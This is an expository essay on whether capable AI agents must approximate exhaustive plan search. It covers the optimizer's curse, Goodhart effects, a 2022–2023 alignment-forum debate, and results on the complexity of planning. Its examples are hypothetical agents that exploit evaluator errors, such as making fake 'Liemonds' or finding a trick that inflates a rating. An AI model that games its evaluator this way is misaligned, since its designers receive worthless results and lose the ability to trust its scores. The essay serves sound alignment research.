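# Do competent agents need to approximate exhaustive plan search, and must the approximation be adversarially robust?

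## Plans, scores, and why choosing the highest score selects for mistakes

Planning means choosing what to do by predicting where different courses of action would lead and comparing the results. A chess program does this when it looks several moves ahead, and a delivery firm's software does it when it compares routes. The most thorough way to plan is to list everything the agent could do, score each option, and carry out the one with the highest score. Machines can do this only on small problems. Researchers still use it as a model of an ideal agent, and some have drawn conclusions from it about how real agents will behave and fail. Those conclusions hold only if real agents resemble the ideal in the relevant respects.

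Some vocabulary first. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that an agent could carry out. The *plan space* is the set of all plans open to the agent. A *world model* is the part of the agent that predicts what its actions would lead to, and an *evaluator* is whatever gives a plan or its predicted outcome a score. The evaluator might be a neural network that estimates the chance of winning, a program that runs tests on a piece of code, or a person reading a proposal. Write $P$ for the plan space, $m(p)$ for the outcome that the world model predicts for plan $p$, and $v$ for the evaluator. Exhaustive search then returns

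$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} v(m(p))$$

where *argmax* is the operation of choosing the option with the highest score. The formula guarantees the highest score and nothing more. Whether $p^*$ is also a good plan depends on $m$ and $v$.

### How many plans there are

An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans. A computer that scored a billion plans per second would need about 3,200 years to score them all. Adding one more step would raise that to 32,000 years. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast could cover only three more steps in the same time.

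Fixed sequences are also the easy case. If the world can respond in more than one way, a good plan has to cover each response. Suppose every action has two possible outcomes. Over 20 steps, the agent might have to act in any of 1,048,575 different situations. A complete plan specifies one of ten actions for each situation, so the number of possible plans is a 1 followed by 1,048,575 zeros.

A search can find the best plan without scoring every plan. A courier who crosses a town by turning left or right at each of three junctions has eight possible routes. *Exhaustive search* times all eight. *Exact search* is any method that is certain to return the highest-scoring plan, whether or not it scores them all. Suppose the courier has timed the four routes that begin with a left turn, and the quickest takes 25 minutes. If the courier turns right first, both ways of reaching the last junction take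 27 minutes. The courier can therefore rule out all four right-hand routes without timing any of them to the end, and 25 minutes is certain to be the best time. *Approximate search* scores or generates only some plans and may miss the best. For example, the courier might take the quicker road at each junction without checking what comes after it. If the first road on the right takes 5 minutes and the first on the left takes 10, the courier turns right and ends up on a route that takes more than 27 minutes.

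The best-known mathematical model of an agent that weighs every course of action is AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds it up from a simpler case in which the agent knows exactly how its environment responds. If the actions, the observations and the agent's lifetime are all finite, the agent can behave in only finitely many ways, and checking them all finds the one that earns the most reward. Hutter considers this case trivial because the environment is fully known. AIXI drops that assumption. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the weighted mixture.

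In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all those environments with those weights. They add that no computer can run it. Hutter's reduced version, AIXItl, is measured only against agents whose programs have at most $l$ bits and take at most time $t$. Its computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit doubles it. Genewein and colleagues consider such brute-force approximations more interesting in theory than in practice.

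### The optimizer's curse

Even if computing power were free and the agent could score every plan, there would still be a problem with the scores. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) classifies it as a case of regression to the mean.

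Choosing the plan with the highest score can introduce an upward bias, even when no plan's score was biased beforehand. Let plan $i$ have true worth $\mu_i$ and score $V_i = \mu_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the evaluator's error and averages zero. The chosen plan's score is at least as high as the truly best plan's score, which on average equals the best plan's true worth. That true worth is at least as high as the chosen plan's true worth. So the chosen plan's score is on average at least as high as its true worth, and strictly higher if the errors have any chance of changing the order.

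Smith and Winkler's own illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of one. The highest of three such scores averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The winner escapes overrating only if all three errors happen to be negative, which is one time in eight. With ten options it is one time in 1,024. The same calculation for larger numbers of equally good plans gives:

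| Plans scored | Average overrating of the winner (in standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| $10^{20}$ | 9.3 |

The overrating grows without limit as the number of plans $n$ increases, but slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The last row also overstates it for most real evaluators, because it treats all $10^{20}$ errors as independent. Plans that differ in one step will usually get similar scores and similar errors.

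In this example the agent is disappointed but no worse off, since every plan was worth the same. Real options differ in value, so a mistaken choice leaves the agent worse off, but the curse is also weaker. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the average overrating is 0.54 (the 2006 paper had 0.22), and the highest score belongs to the best option 73% of the time. When they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. So if an evaluator's errors are small next to the real differences between three plans, the highest-scoring plan is rarely the wrong choice and is overrated only slightly on average.

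Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mark down high scores according to how noisy they are. Before looking at any scores, the agent needs a prior, meaning a distribution that describes how much plans of this sort tend to be worth. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives a corrected value of

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(V_i - m).$$

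If true worth and error have equal variance, the correction halves each score's distance from the mean. If all the plans are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and the correction moves every score to $m$. If all the scores are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same and the agent only expects less from the top plan. Unequal noise can change the choice. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 falls to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 falls to 1.6, so the agent chooses the second plan. Choosing the plan with the highest corrected score adds no bias, because each corrected score is already the plan's expected true worth given all the scores.

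That guarantee holds only if the prior and the assumed sizes of the errors are right. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that recommends the method to general readers, objected that the corrected values still rest on earlier estimates and might mask old mistakes. This objection matters little for a choice among three investments, but it is serious for a search over a vast plan space, because a description of the errors that fits familiar plans may be badly wrong about the strange ones that a wide search reaches. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates the two situations. In "regressional" failure, score and worth correlate imperfectly, and the advice is to "just use Bayes". In "extremal" failure, optimization pushes the agent out of the range where the correlation existed, which is much harder to anticipate.

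The harm from choosing the highest score also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the measure becomes less useful extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law, where huge errors are far more frequent, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so stricter selection does damage. By the paper's rules of thumb, a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal remains a useful guide down to about the top one in 50 billion if the errors are normal, but selecting less than the top 14% may already backfire if they follow a power law. Exhaustive search over $10^{20}$ plans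 is stricter than both thresholds, because it keeps only one plan.

A model that performs well in tests can still overrate the plans it scores highest. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities to maximize employment, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. They then applied a standard method: fit a model to past placements, choose the assignments it rates highest, and use its predictions to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. (The method's developers have since established real gains using an evaluation that does not depend on a model.) Bastani and colleagues also construct cases in which the false gain persists even though the model is accurate and well calibrated on held-out data and a second model, trained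 on separate data, is used to check the result. This can happen because both models can err in the same direction where data are sparse, and optimization shifts decisions toward those cases.

### Where the pressure comes from

None of these failures required an enemy, although the usual word for the worst of them, "adversarial", suggests one. An evaluator makes an ordinary error when it scores a plan it happens to encounter somewhat too high or too low. An *adversarial input* is a plan or situation that the evaluator scores far above its true worth and that was found by selection rather than chance. *Adversarial robustness* is how well an evaluator or agent keeps working when something is selecting for its errors.

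Suppose an evaluator's errors are normally distributed, except that it overrates one plan in a billion by 100 standard deviations. This flaw hardly affects its average error. An agent that draws a thousand plans at random and takes the highest-scoring one has about a one-in-a-million chance of encountering a flawed plan. An agent that searches all $10^{20}$ plans will encounter a hundred billion of them and will almost certainly choose one. For the same evaluator, how much the flaw matters depends on how many plans the agent considers and how it finds them.

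In computer security, the pressure comes from an attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has modified to change a model's prediction, and explicitly leaves plain inaccuracy out of its survey of attacks. The pressure can also come from an agent's own search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study design problems, such as proteins and robot bodies, where the only data come from past experiments. The usual approach trains a network to predict a design's quality, then changes the design step by step to raise the prediction. The search drifts towards designs unlike any in the data, which the network rates highly but which may be worthless or invalid. Trabucco and colleagues call these inputs adversarial, although there is no attacker. Their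 method runs the same search during training, lowers the network's scores for the designs it finds, and then allows the final search no more steps than the training searches had. The method performed best on four of seven tasks, but it protects only the region that those short searches can reach.

An agent's own search and an outside opponent select for different things. The search selects for a high score, which is true worth plus error, so it favors both real quality and overestimates. If worth and error are both normal and vary equally, half of the winning plan's margin over the average plan is real. An outside opponent can select for error alone, and may prefer plans that are truly bad. A program that loses to a determined opponent may therefore plan well when it has none, although an agent's own search can still mislead it without an opponent.

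Training can also favor exploiting a scorer's mistakes, even in a system that never searches over plans once it is in use. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, points out that when a helper model provides the training signal for a main system, the "adversary" may simply be the optimization process that adjusts the main system's weights. The paper estimates that the incentive to exploit the helper is high when the main system is trained to get good scores from it, and low when the main system only learns to imitate examples.

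That leaves three questions. Does an agent that does well in a complicated world have to do something like exhaustive search, reduced to fit its computing power? If so, do the reduced versions keep working as problems get bigger? And will the agent's search find plans that its evaluator wrongly rates highly, so that the evaluator has to be robust to that search? Contributors to AI alignment forums debated all three together in 2022 and 2023.

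## The 2022–2023 dispute over three imagined agents

In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker published an argument against two ways of building an AI agent. In one, part of the agent proposes plans and aims only to get a high score from an evaluator. In the other, the agent scores every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score. Turner and Baker argued that either design makes the agent search for errors in its evaluator, whatever goal the designers had in mind, and they did not expect anyone to build an evaluator that could withstand that search. They concluded that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, should drop both designs.

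They illustrated this with a parable about two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well. Evaluation-child cares only about how his mother would rate his plans, so each day he carries out the plan that his mental model of her rates highest. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well, and he discards plans that he expects to lead to anything else. At first the two act alike. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he drifts towards plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher and his model of her rates those plans slightly higher. Eventually he works out that if he covers a blackboard in certain scribbles and tilts his head by 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan.

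Value-child also uses an evaluator, since he has to judge which plans involve hard work. In December 2022 Turner and Baker amended their essay to clarify that they object only to agents that mainly or solely optimize the evaluator's output. Their objection applies to someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as the most fun, but not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

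These two children differ in how many plans they consider and in what they care about. The number of plans clearly matters, since a search of the whole plan space will find very rare flaws that a choice among five will almost always miss. What the children care about matters less directly. If both have the same list of plans and the same mistaken estimates of hard work, they will choose the same plan. Caring about the outcome makes a difference only if it changes which plans a child thinks of, or leads him to check an estimate that looks too good.

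Readers raised several objections in the comments, including that planning may be too useful to give up. If searching for high-scoring plans makes systems more capable, people will build systems that do it, and other systems may learn to do it without being designed to. Turner answered that he did not object to planning itself. He considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and he thinks most of the work is in coming up with them. He resisted describing this as an argmax over a smaller set of plans because that description obscures how they were generated.

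Another commenter argued that an AI that takes the argmax, or comes as close as it can, would beat one that does not if both started with equal resources. Turner thought this was backwards. An agent that considers every plan puts effort into finding plans that fool its evaluator, and more into making the evaluator resist them. A rival that never thinks of those plans avoids both kinds of work. Who is right depends on the evaluator. If it accurately predicts what the two agents are competing for, such as money, wider search finds better plans and should win as long as the gains outweigh the resources used for searching. If it has rare but very large errors, wider search eventually finds plans it greatly overrates, and the agent ends up with a high score and little money.

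Turner used a human being as his example of a safe planner. A commenter pointed out that people fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else is trying to deceive the victim. The commenter thought that many such ideas came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and would then come across dangerous ideas about as often. Turner accepted that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but said that his case against maximizing an evaluator's output did not depend on how common they were.

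### Diamonds and Liemonds

The argument resumed in 2023, when someone started a forum thread by asking why an AI system's safety would have to withstand adversarial pressure if nobody is attacking it. They already understood why a public chatbot has to withstand hostile users. One participant, called the proponent here, answered that the agent's own planner applies the pressure. Suppose an agent has a value network that scores situations, an action network that suggests actions and a world model that predicts their results. The agent tries out suggested actions in the world model and carries out the one with the best-scoring outcome. If the value network overrates some situations, this procedure will tend to lead the agent to them. The proponent could not think of a design that might surpass human ability without having this problem.

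A second participant, the sceptic, replied that a planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses. People build on methods that have worked before, rather than running through every possible plan and accepting whichever scores highest. They also avoid methods likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible. An agent that knows its evaluator is imperfect has the same reason to be careful.

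They discussed an agent whose designers want diamonds. Its evaluator counts diamonds correctly but also counts fake diamonds called "Liemonds". Suppose a diamond takes 100 units of resources to make and a Liemond takes 1. With 1,000 units, the agent can make 10 diamonds for a score of 10, or 1,000 Liemonds for a score of 1,000. The designers value the first result at 10 and the second at 0.

The proponent expected a capable agent to find the Liemond plan and carry it out. The sceptic asked why it would look for such a plan. Making Liemonds requires different steps from making diamonds, so the agent will not produce them by accident. Training rewarded it for getting diamonds, which strengthened whatever in the network led it to them. If it now reads books or asks people how to get diamonds, nearly everything it learns will be about real ones. It may also have a general problem-solving routine,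 but it would give that routine goals like "get diamonds" rather than "make my evaluator's output as large as possible". As it learned more about real diamonds, its concept of a diamond would become more accurate.

The proponent replied that capable agents think of things that never came up in training. A person who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that someone can later run their minds on a computer. Natural selection gave people the wish to save lives, but minds on a computer pass on no genes. The plan is therefore a malfunction if judged by whether it passes on genes, but the person considers it a good idea. In the same way, Liemonds are a mistake from the designers' point of view but not from the agent's.

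On this reply, caution helps an agent only with errors that it would recognize if it looked more closely. For example, a plan might appear to produce diamonds only because the world model has left out a step, and an agent that distrusts unusually high scores could check the plan and avoid the loss. But if the agent's settled standard really does include liemonds, checking would only confirm that the plan produces what the agent values. The sceptic's argument then depends on the agent never comparing the two plans, or on its standard having improved by the time it does.

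### The three designs

The two participants suspected that they had different agents in mind, so they described three specific designs.

The proponent's design has a world model that can generate complete *histories*, meaning courses of events that include the agent's own action. The agent gives each history $h$ a score $U(h)$, draws one at random with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

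and takes the action that the history contains. The number $T$ works like temperature in physics. When it is high, all histories are almost equally likely. As it approaches zero, the agent almost always draws the highest-scoring history, so the rule turns into argmax.

In a small example, this rule chooses among a million histories. In one of them the agent makes 1,000 Liemonds, in a thousand it makes 10 diamonds, and in the rest it makes nothing. At $T = 200$ it makes nothing 99.9% of the time. Diamonds become more likely than nothing only when $T$ falls below about 1.45, but at $T = 1.4$ the single Liemond history is more than $10^{300}$ times as likely as all the others combined. No temperature gives the agent more than about a 0.11% chance of making diamonds. Replacing argmax with a softer rule of this sort therefore does not remove the danger when the flawed plan's score is this far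 ahead, contrary to what one commenter on Turner and Baker's essay had suggested.

The sceptic agreed that an agent which chose in this way would need an adversarially robust $U$, but denied that anyone could build such an agent, because the sum in the formula runs over every possible history. The proponent answered that the sum is sometimes easy to compute exactly, for instance when the world model has a tree structure, and that in other cases a neural network could learn to approximate the result. The sceptic proposed instead to train a generator on histories that went well, draw a limited number of histories from it, score them and take the best. As a comparison, the sceptic was willing to bet that if a face-image generator produced 10,000 pictures, the ones that a flawed face detector scored highest would still show faces.

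A piece of mathematics from the comments on the earlier essay seems to make the two methods equivalent. Let $P_0$ be the generator's distribution over histories. Suppose we want a new distribution $P$ that has a high average score but pays a price for departing from $P_0$:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_P[U(h)] - T \sum_h P(h) \ln \frac{P(h)}{P_0(h)}$$

The solution is $P(h) \propto P_0(h)\, e^{U(h)/T}$. The proponent's rule is the special case where $P_0$ is uniform over histories. So sampling from a learned generator and then favouring high scores looks like the same rule with a better $P_0$.

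The equivalence holds only for an agent that samples exactly from the new distribution. Suppose the generator almost always produces diamond histories and gives the Liemond history a probability of $10^{-100}$. At $T = 1.4$ the exponential factor for 1,000 Liemonds is about $10^{310}$, so exact sampling still picks the Liemonds almost every time. An agent that draws 10,000 histories from the generator and keeps the best has only about a $10^{-96}$ chance of drawing the Liemond history. This protection depends on both the small number of draws and the tiny probability of Liemonds on each draw. If a more inventive generator produced Liemonds once in 10,000 draws, the same agent would draw them at least once 63% of the time, and would choose them whenever it did.

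The participants then considered an *actor* trained by a *critic*, which scores the actor's behaviour during training. The actor is a policy, a rule that maps a situation directly to an action, and it does not use the critic when it acts. The sceptic considered this decisive. Suppose training rewarded an agent for earning money through tasks, and the critic would also have given a high score to counterfeit money. If the agent never came close to counterfeiting during training, the critic never trained it to counterfeit.

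How well that argument works depends on the training method. In one common method, the actor tries an action and training makes it more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted. Errors that the actor never runs into cannot teach it anything. Another method calculates how the critic's score $Q$ would change if the action were slightly different, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the score. For an actor $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the adjustment in situation $s$ follows

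$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a = \pi_\theta(s)}.$$

The last factor describes how the critic scores nearby actions, including ones the actor has never tried, so training can move the actor towards actions that the critic wrongly scores too high. The proponent had this kind of training in mind when arguing that the actor picks up information about the critic's weaknesses.

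The proponent's example was a critic that overvalues blue diamonds. Training would push the actor harder towards blue diamonds than towards others, and it would learn to favour blue. In a new room with a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting diamonds. The sceptic's argument does not cover this case, because the actor did encounter the critic's bias in training. But the actor learned its wrong preference from ordinary experience, not by searching for a flaw, and designers might notice the preference by testing the actor on ordinary diamonds of different colours.

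They also disagreed about whether training would leave the actor with a general habit of trying odd tricks. The proponent imagined an actor that finds a new error in the critic every 100 training steps, with human feedback correcting each error about 50 steps later. Training rewards the habit for about 50 steps and then merely stops rewarding it, so the habit might survive until the next error. The sceptic still expected it to lose influence, because the habits that produce real diamonds earn rewards throughout.

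The sceptic's own design was a policy trained by reward alone, using plain policy gradient. A large network has one output for predictions and another for actions, and training makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It has no separate evaluator of plans, either in training or in use. The proponent agreed that this comes much closer to training behaviour directly, though it could still learn the wrong behaviour if the reward is wrong. But the proponent doubted that the agent would be competent, because reward shows how well an attempt went but not which actions deserved the credit. That makes learning slow, and the proponent forecast that the method would never produce a generally capable AI. (Language models later put that forecast to the test.) The sceptic thought that even plain versions could do impressive things if the network's actions included mental ones, such as running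 the world model forward. That partly reopens the question of robustness, since a network that learns to imagine several futures and choose between them has some way of comparing them, which may have errors of its own.

### From unworkable to harmless

The sceptic drew a general conclusion from the first design, which runs in three steps:

1. Planning methods that try to imitate "think about all possible plans and pick a good one" become unworkable as problems grow, whether or not they are safe.
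2. People will therefore not build competent agents that use them.
3. The need for an adversarially robust evaluator comes from those methods, so nobody has to worry about it.

The proponent accepted that no agent can go through all plans one by one, but denied that falling short of this makes an agent safe. An agent with limited computing power skips most plans to save time, which does not selectively remove the plans that would fool the evaluator. In the earlier example, one in a billion of $10^{20}$ plans is badly overrated. If the agent discards all but one in a million at random, it still has $10^{14}$ plans, of which about 100,000 are overrated, and the highest-scoring plan will almost certainly be one of them. The proponent made the same point about the actor and the critic. The actor copies the critic's preferences imperfectly, the critic captures human wishes imperfectly, and the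 two sets of errors would cancel out only by remarkable luck.

So the proponent asked the sceptic to name an approximation that makes a search safe and that the actor uses but the first design, run on a neural network, does not.

The best candidate comes from the sceptic's earlier proposal, in which a generator trained on past successes proposes plans and the evaluator scores only a limited number of them. Because the generator and evaluator learn from the same experience, the generator mostly produces the kinds of plan the evaluator has had the most practice judging, rather than a random selection. The evaluator's errors do not need to cancel by luck if the agent rarely considers plans outside the range where the evaluator is accurate. A more capable generator can weaken this protection because, as the proponent pointed out, it will produce a wider range of plans, good and bad. Designers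 can also weaken it if they keep training the generator on the evaluator's scores, since the generator may then move towards plans the evaluator overrates.

The proponent suggested measuring this protection in bits of selection. Choosing the best of $N$ samples applies $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 13 bits for 10,000 samples. If it takes $n$ bits to get the generator to produce a plan that fools the evaluator, an agent can safely use somewhat fewer than $n$. The proponent acknowledged that $n$ might be so large that the problem never arises in practice. By this point the two sides largely agreed that the answer depended on $n$, but they disagreed about how large it was, and neither had measured it.

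### Three meanings of "approximates argmax"

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "approximate". The proponent wrote that even the actor is trying to approximate argmax, and the sceptic denied this. They may both be right, because "approximate argmax" can mean at least three things.

The claim that an agent approximates exhaustive plan search can mean three things. It can mean that the agent's *procedure* resembles exhaustive search, because it generates many plans, scores them and keeps the best. It can mean that the agent's *output* resembles the result of exhaustive search, because its plan scores close to the highest possible, however the agent found it. Or it can mean that *training* pushes towards high scores, whatever the finished agent does. Each meaning depends on a particular evaluator. One commenter pointed out that any behaviour is the argmax of a score that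 gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else, so the claim is empty unless the evaluator is fixed.

| Design | Procedure | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories drawn in proportion to $e^{U(h)/T}$ | Resembles exhaustive search if the agent scores histories one by one, but not if it can compute the sum by a shortcut | Close to the highest score when $T$ is low | Needs none, unless a network has to learn the sampling |
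| Actor trained by a critic | Does not resemble it | Perhaps close in familiar situations, unknown elsewhere | Pushes towards the critic's score |
| Policy trained by reward alone | Does not resemble it, unless the network learns to plan | Perhaps close to the highest reward in familiar situations, unknown elsewhere | Pushes towards reward |

The sceptic's first step is convincing as a claim about procedure, because no agent can score every plan in a rich environment. The third step, however, needs a claim about output. An evaluator's error does harm when the agent carries out an overrated plan, and the harm is the same whether the agent found that plan by listing every alternative or by using a shortcut. A method can therefore avoid the computation that exhaustive search requires and still be just as dangerous, as the first design is whenever a shortcut for the sum exists. To get from the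 first step to the third, the sceptic would have to show that no method can feasibly find plans with near-maximal scores, and the thread contains no argument for that.

The proponent's argument has a similar gap. The proponent claimed that an actor trained until it could improve no further would be an argmax agent. This claim about training implies something about the actor's output only in situations that training covered thoroughly, and the dispute is about the other situations. An actor can learn to take almost exactly the actions its critic rates highest in familiar situations and still have no tendency to find the critic's worst errors in unfamiliar ones.

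The output meaning also bears on whether competent agents must approximate argmax. In the Liemond example, an agent that makes 10 diamonds gets 1% of the highest possible score, so it approximates argmax very poorly, but it does as well as any agent could at what its designers wanted. Competent agents score close to the maximum if the evaluator has no large errors at the top of its range, but if it does have such errors, the most useful agent scores well below the maximum.

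### How people plan

Both sides used human beings as evidence. The sceptic argued that people prove an agent can be competent without searching hard against its own judgement. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay thought that people choose plans more or less by optimizing the output of an internal evaluator, and that no generally capable AI could do without this. Turner strongly disagreed. He predicted that if someone searched all possible plans for the one a person's own values rate highest, the result would probably be garbage, such as a plan to lie twitching on the floor.

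Another comment described a position between the two, in which the brain combines a sense of what plausible plans look like with a judgement of whether a plan would achieve the goal. Without the sense of plausibility, a search for the highest-rated plan would turn up nonsense. Someone replied by asking whether this was still an evaluator that also scored familiarity. The answer matters when familiarity is hard to judge. An evaluator that scores familiarity can mistake a strange plan for a familiar one, and a wide enough search will find the plans it misjudges. A planner that mostly thinks of familiar plans in the first place seldom has to make that judgement.

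## What is proved about the cost of planning

The sceptic is right that planning by "thinking about all possible plans" becomes unworkable as problems grow, if the agent scores the plans one by one. But an agent can sometimes find the plan that such a search would return with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Finding the best plan without listing the plans

Take a problem with 1,000 possible states, 10 actions and 20 steps, in which every action has one known result and a known reward. The agent has $10^{20}$ action sequences to choose from. *Dynamic programming*, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best of them in about 200,000 look-ups by working backwards. For each state with one step left, it records which action earns the most. For each state with two steps left, it adds each action's immediate reward to the value it has already recorded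 for the state that the action leads to, and again keeps the best. In general, if action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ and earns $r(s,a)$, the best total with $k$ steps left is

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V_{k-1}(s') \,\right], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

Each of the 20 rounds covers 10 actions in each of 1,000 states, for a total of 200,000 look-ups. The agent doesn't have to check every sequence separately because vast numbers of them pass through the same state with the same number of steps left. The best way to continue from there is the same for all of them, so the agent works it out once.

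The calculation takes longer but is still feasible when chance determines which of several states an action leads to. The agent averages $V_{k-1}$ over those states, which multiplies the work by at most 1,000. A plan must now specify an action for every state at every step, so there are $10^{20{,}000}$ plans, but the agent can still find the best one with about 200 million look-ups.

The method requires the state to contain everything that affects what happens next, and the total score to be a sum of rewards for single steps. A person who gives each whole plan one mark may mark two plans differently even though both pass through the same state, in which case the agent can't merge them.

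*Belief propagation* applies the same idea to models in which many quantities influence each other. Suppose 20 quantities can each take 10 values, and 19 links join them into a tree, meaning a network without loops. There are $10^{20}$ combinations, but each link needs only a table of 100 weights, or 1,900 weights in all. The calculation starts at the tips of the tree. Each quantity $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ a list of ten numbers that sum up the whole branch behind it:

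$$m_{i \to j}(x_j) = \sum_{x_i} w_{ij}(x_i, x_j) \prod_{k} m_{k \to i}(x_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the link's table and $k$ runs over the other neighbours of $i$. Combining the lists that reach any one quantity gives the sum over all $10^{20}$ combinations. With a maximum in place of the sum, the same procedure finds the best combination. This is the kind of shortcut that the proponent had in mind for the agent that samples histories by utility, and it works only if the utility splits into one term per link. Loops in the network force the calculation to treat groups of quantities as one, and the cost grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

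Neither shortcut makes the chosen plan safer. The reward table in the first example has 10,000 entries. If one entry is 100 when it should be 1, dynamic programming will find the best route to it from every state that can reach it, and the chosen plan will include that route whenever doing so gives the highest total reward according to the table.

### Where exact planning becomes hard

Dynamic programming needs a table with a row for every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially, as the number of plans does. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 states, and a hundred give about $10^{30}$. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) therefore describes these problems as efficiently solvable in theory but calls for more research on practical methods for large ones. "Efficiently" here means in *polynomial time*, so the running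 time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, in this case the table.

Planners usually work from a shorter description. In the planning language STRIPS, a problem consists of a list of facts, a goal, and a set of operators. Each operator has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which are facts it makes true or false. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE, and complexity theorists do not expect such a method to exist.

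A planning problem with a short description can require a very long plan. Suppose an odometer has 40 on-off digits and one operator per digit. Each operator turns its digit on and all lower digits off, but works only when the lower digits are all on. The shortest plan for going from all off to all on takes about a trillion steps. Bylander's result holds even if the agent knows the starting state, each action's outcome is certain, and each operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

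The result also applies to the agents the sceptic prefers, which accept any plan that works, because Bylander asked only whether a plan exists. Bylander opened with an argument much like the sceptic's, that an intractable theory cannot explain intelligence because no creature has time for intractable computations. But Bylander accepted heuristic methods, which solve most cases quickly but not all of them, where partial or approximate solutions are good enough.

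Hidden information makes planning hard even when there are few states. In a *partially observed* problem, the agent sees only signals that depend on the state. Two histories that end in the same state may leave the agent with different beliefs about which state it is in, so it can't merge them as dynamic programming does. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in such problems over a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*, is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that an agent most likely can't act optimally with polynomial time and memory per decision, even after unlimited computation in advance. Training is computation in advance, so this limit applies to the sceptic's trained policies as well as to planners.

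Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that the problem is *undecidable* when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Unlike the PSPACE results, this one needs no assumption about complexity classes. It matters less in practice, because an agent with a finite life never faces an infinite horizon. An agent that values rewards less the later they come can also get within any fixed margin of the best result by ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps.

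### Whether settling for less helps

An agent that cannot compute the best plan may also be unable to guarantee one that comes close. For partially observed problems, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value unless P = PSPACE. For policies that react only to the latest observation, the condition is P = NP. The reason is easiest to see in problems where it is hard to tell whether any policy has a value above zero. A method that guaranteed even 1% of the best value would have to return such a policy whenever one existed, so it would settle that question.

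Planning can be hard even when the agent sees the full state. If the problem is described by a compact set of rules instead of a table, getting within a fixed amount of the best value provably takes more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. But these theorems concern guarantees that hold for every problem, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms come close to the best value on many problems.

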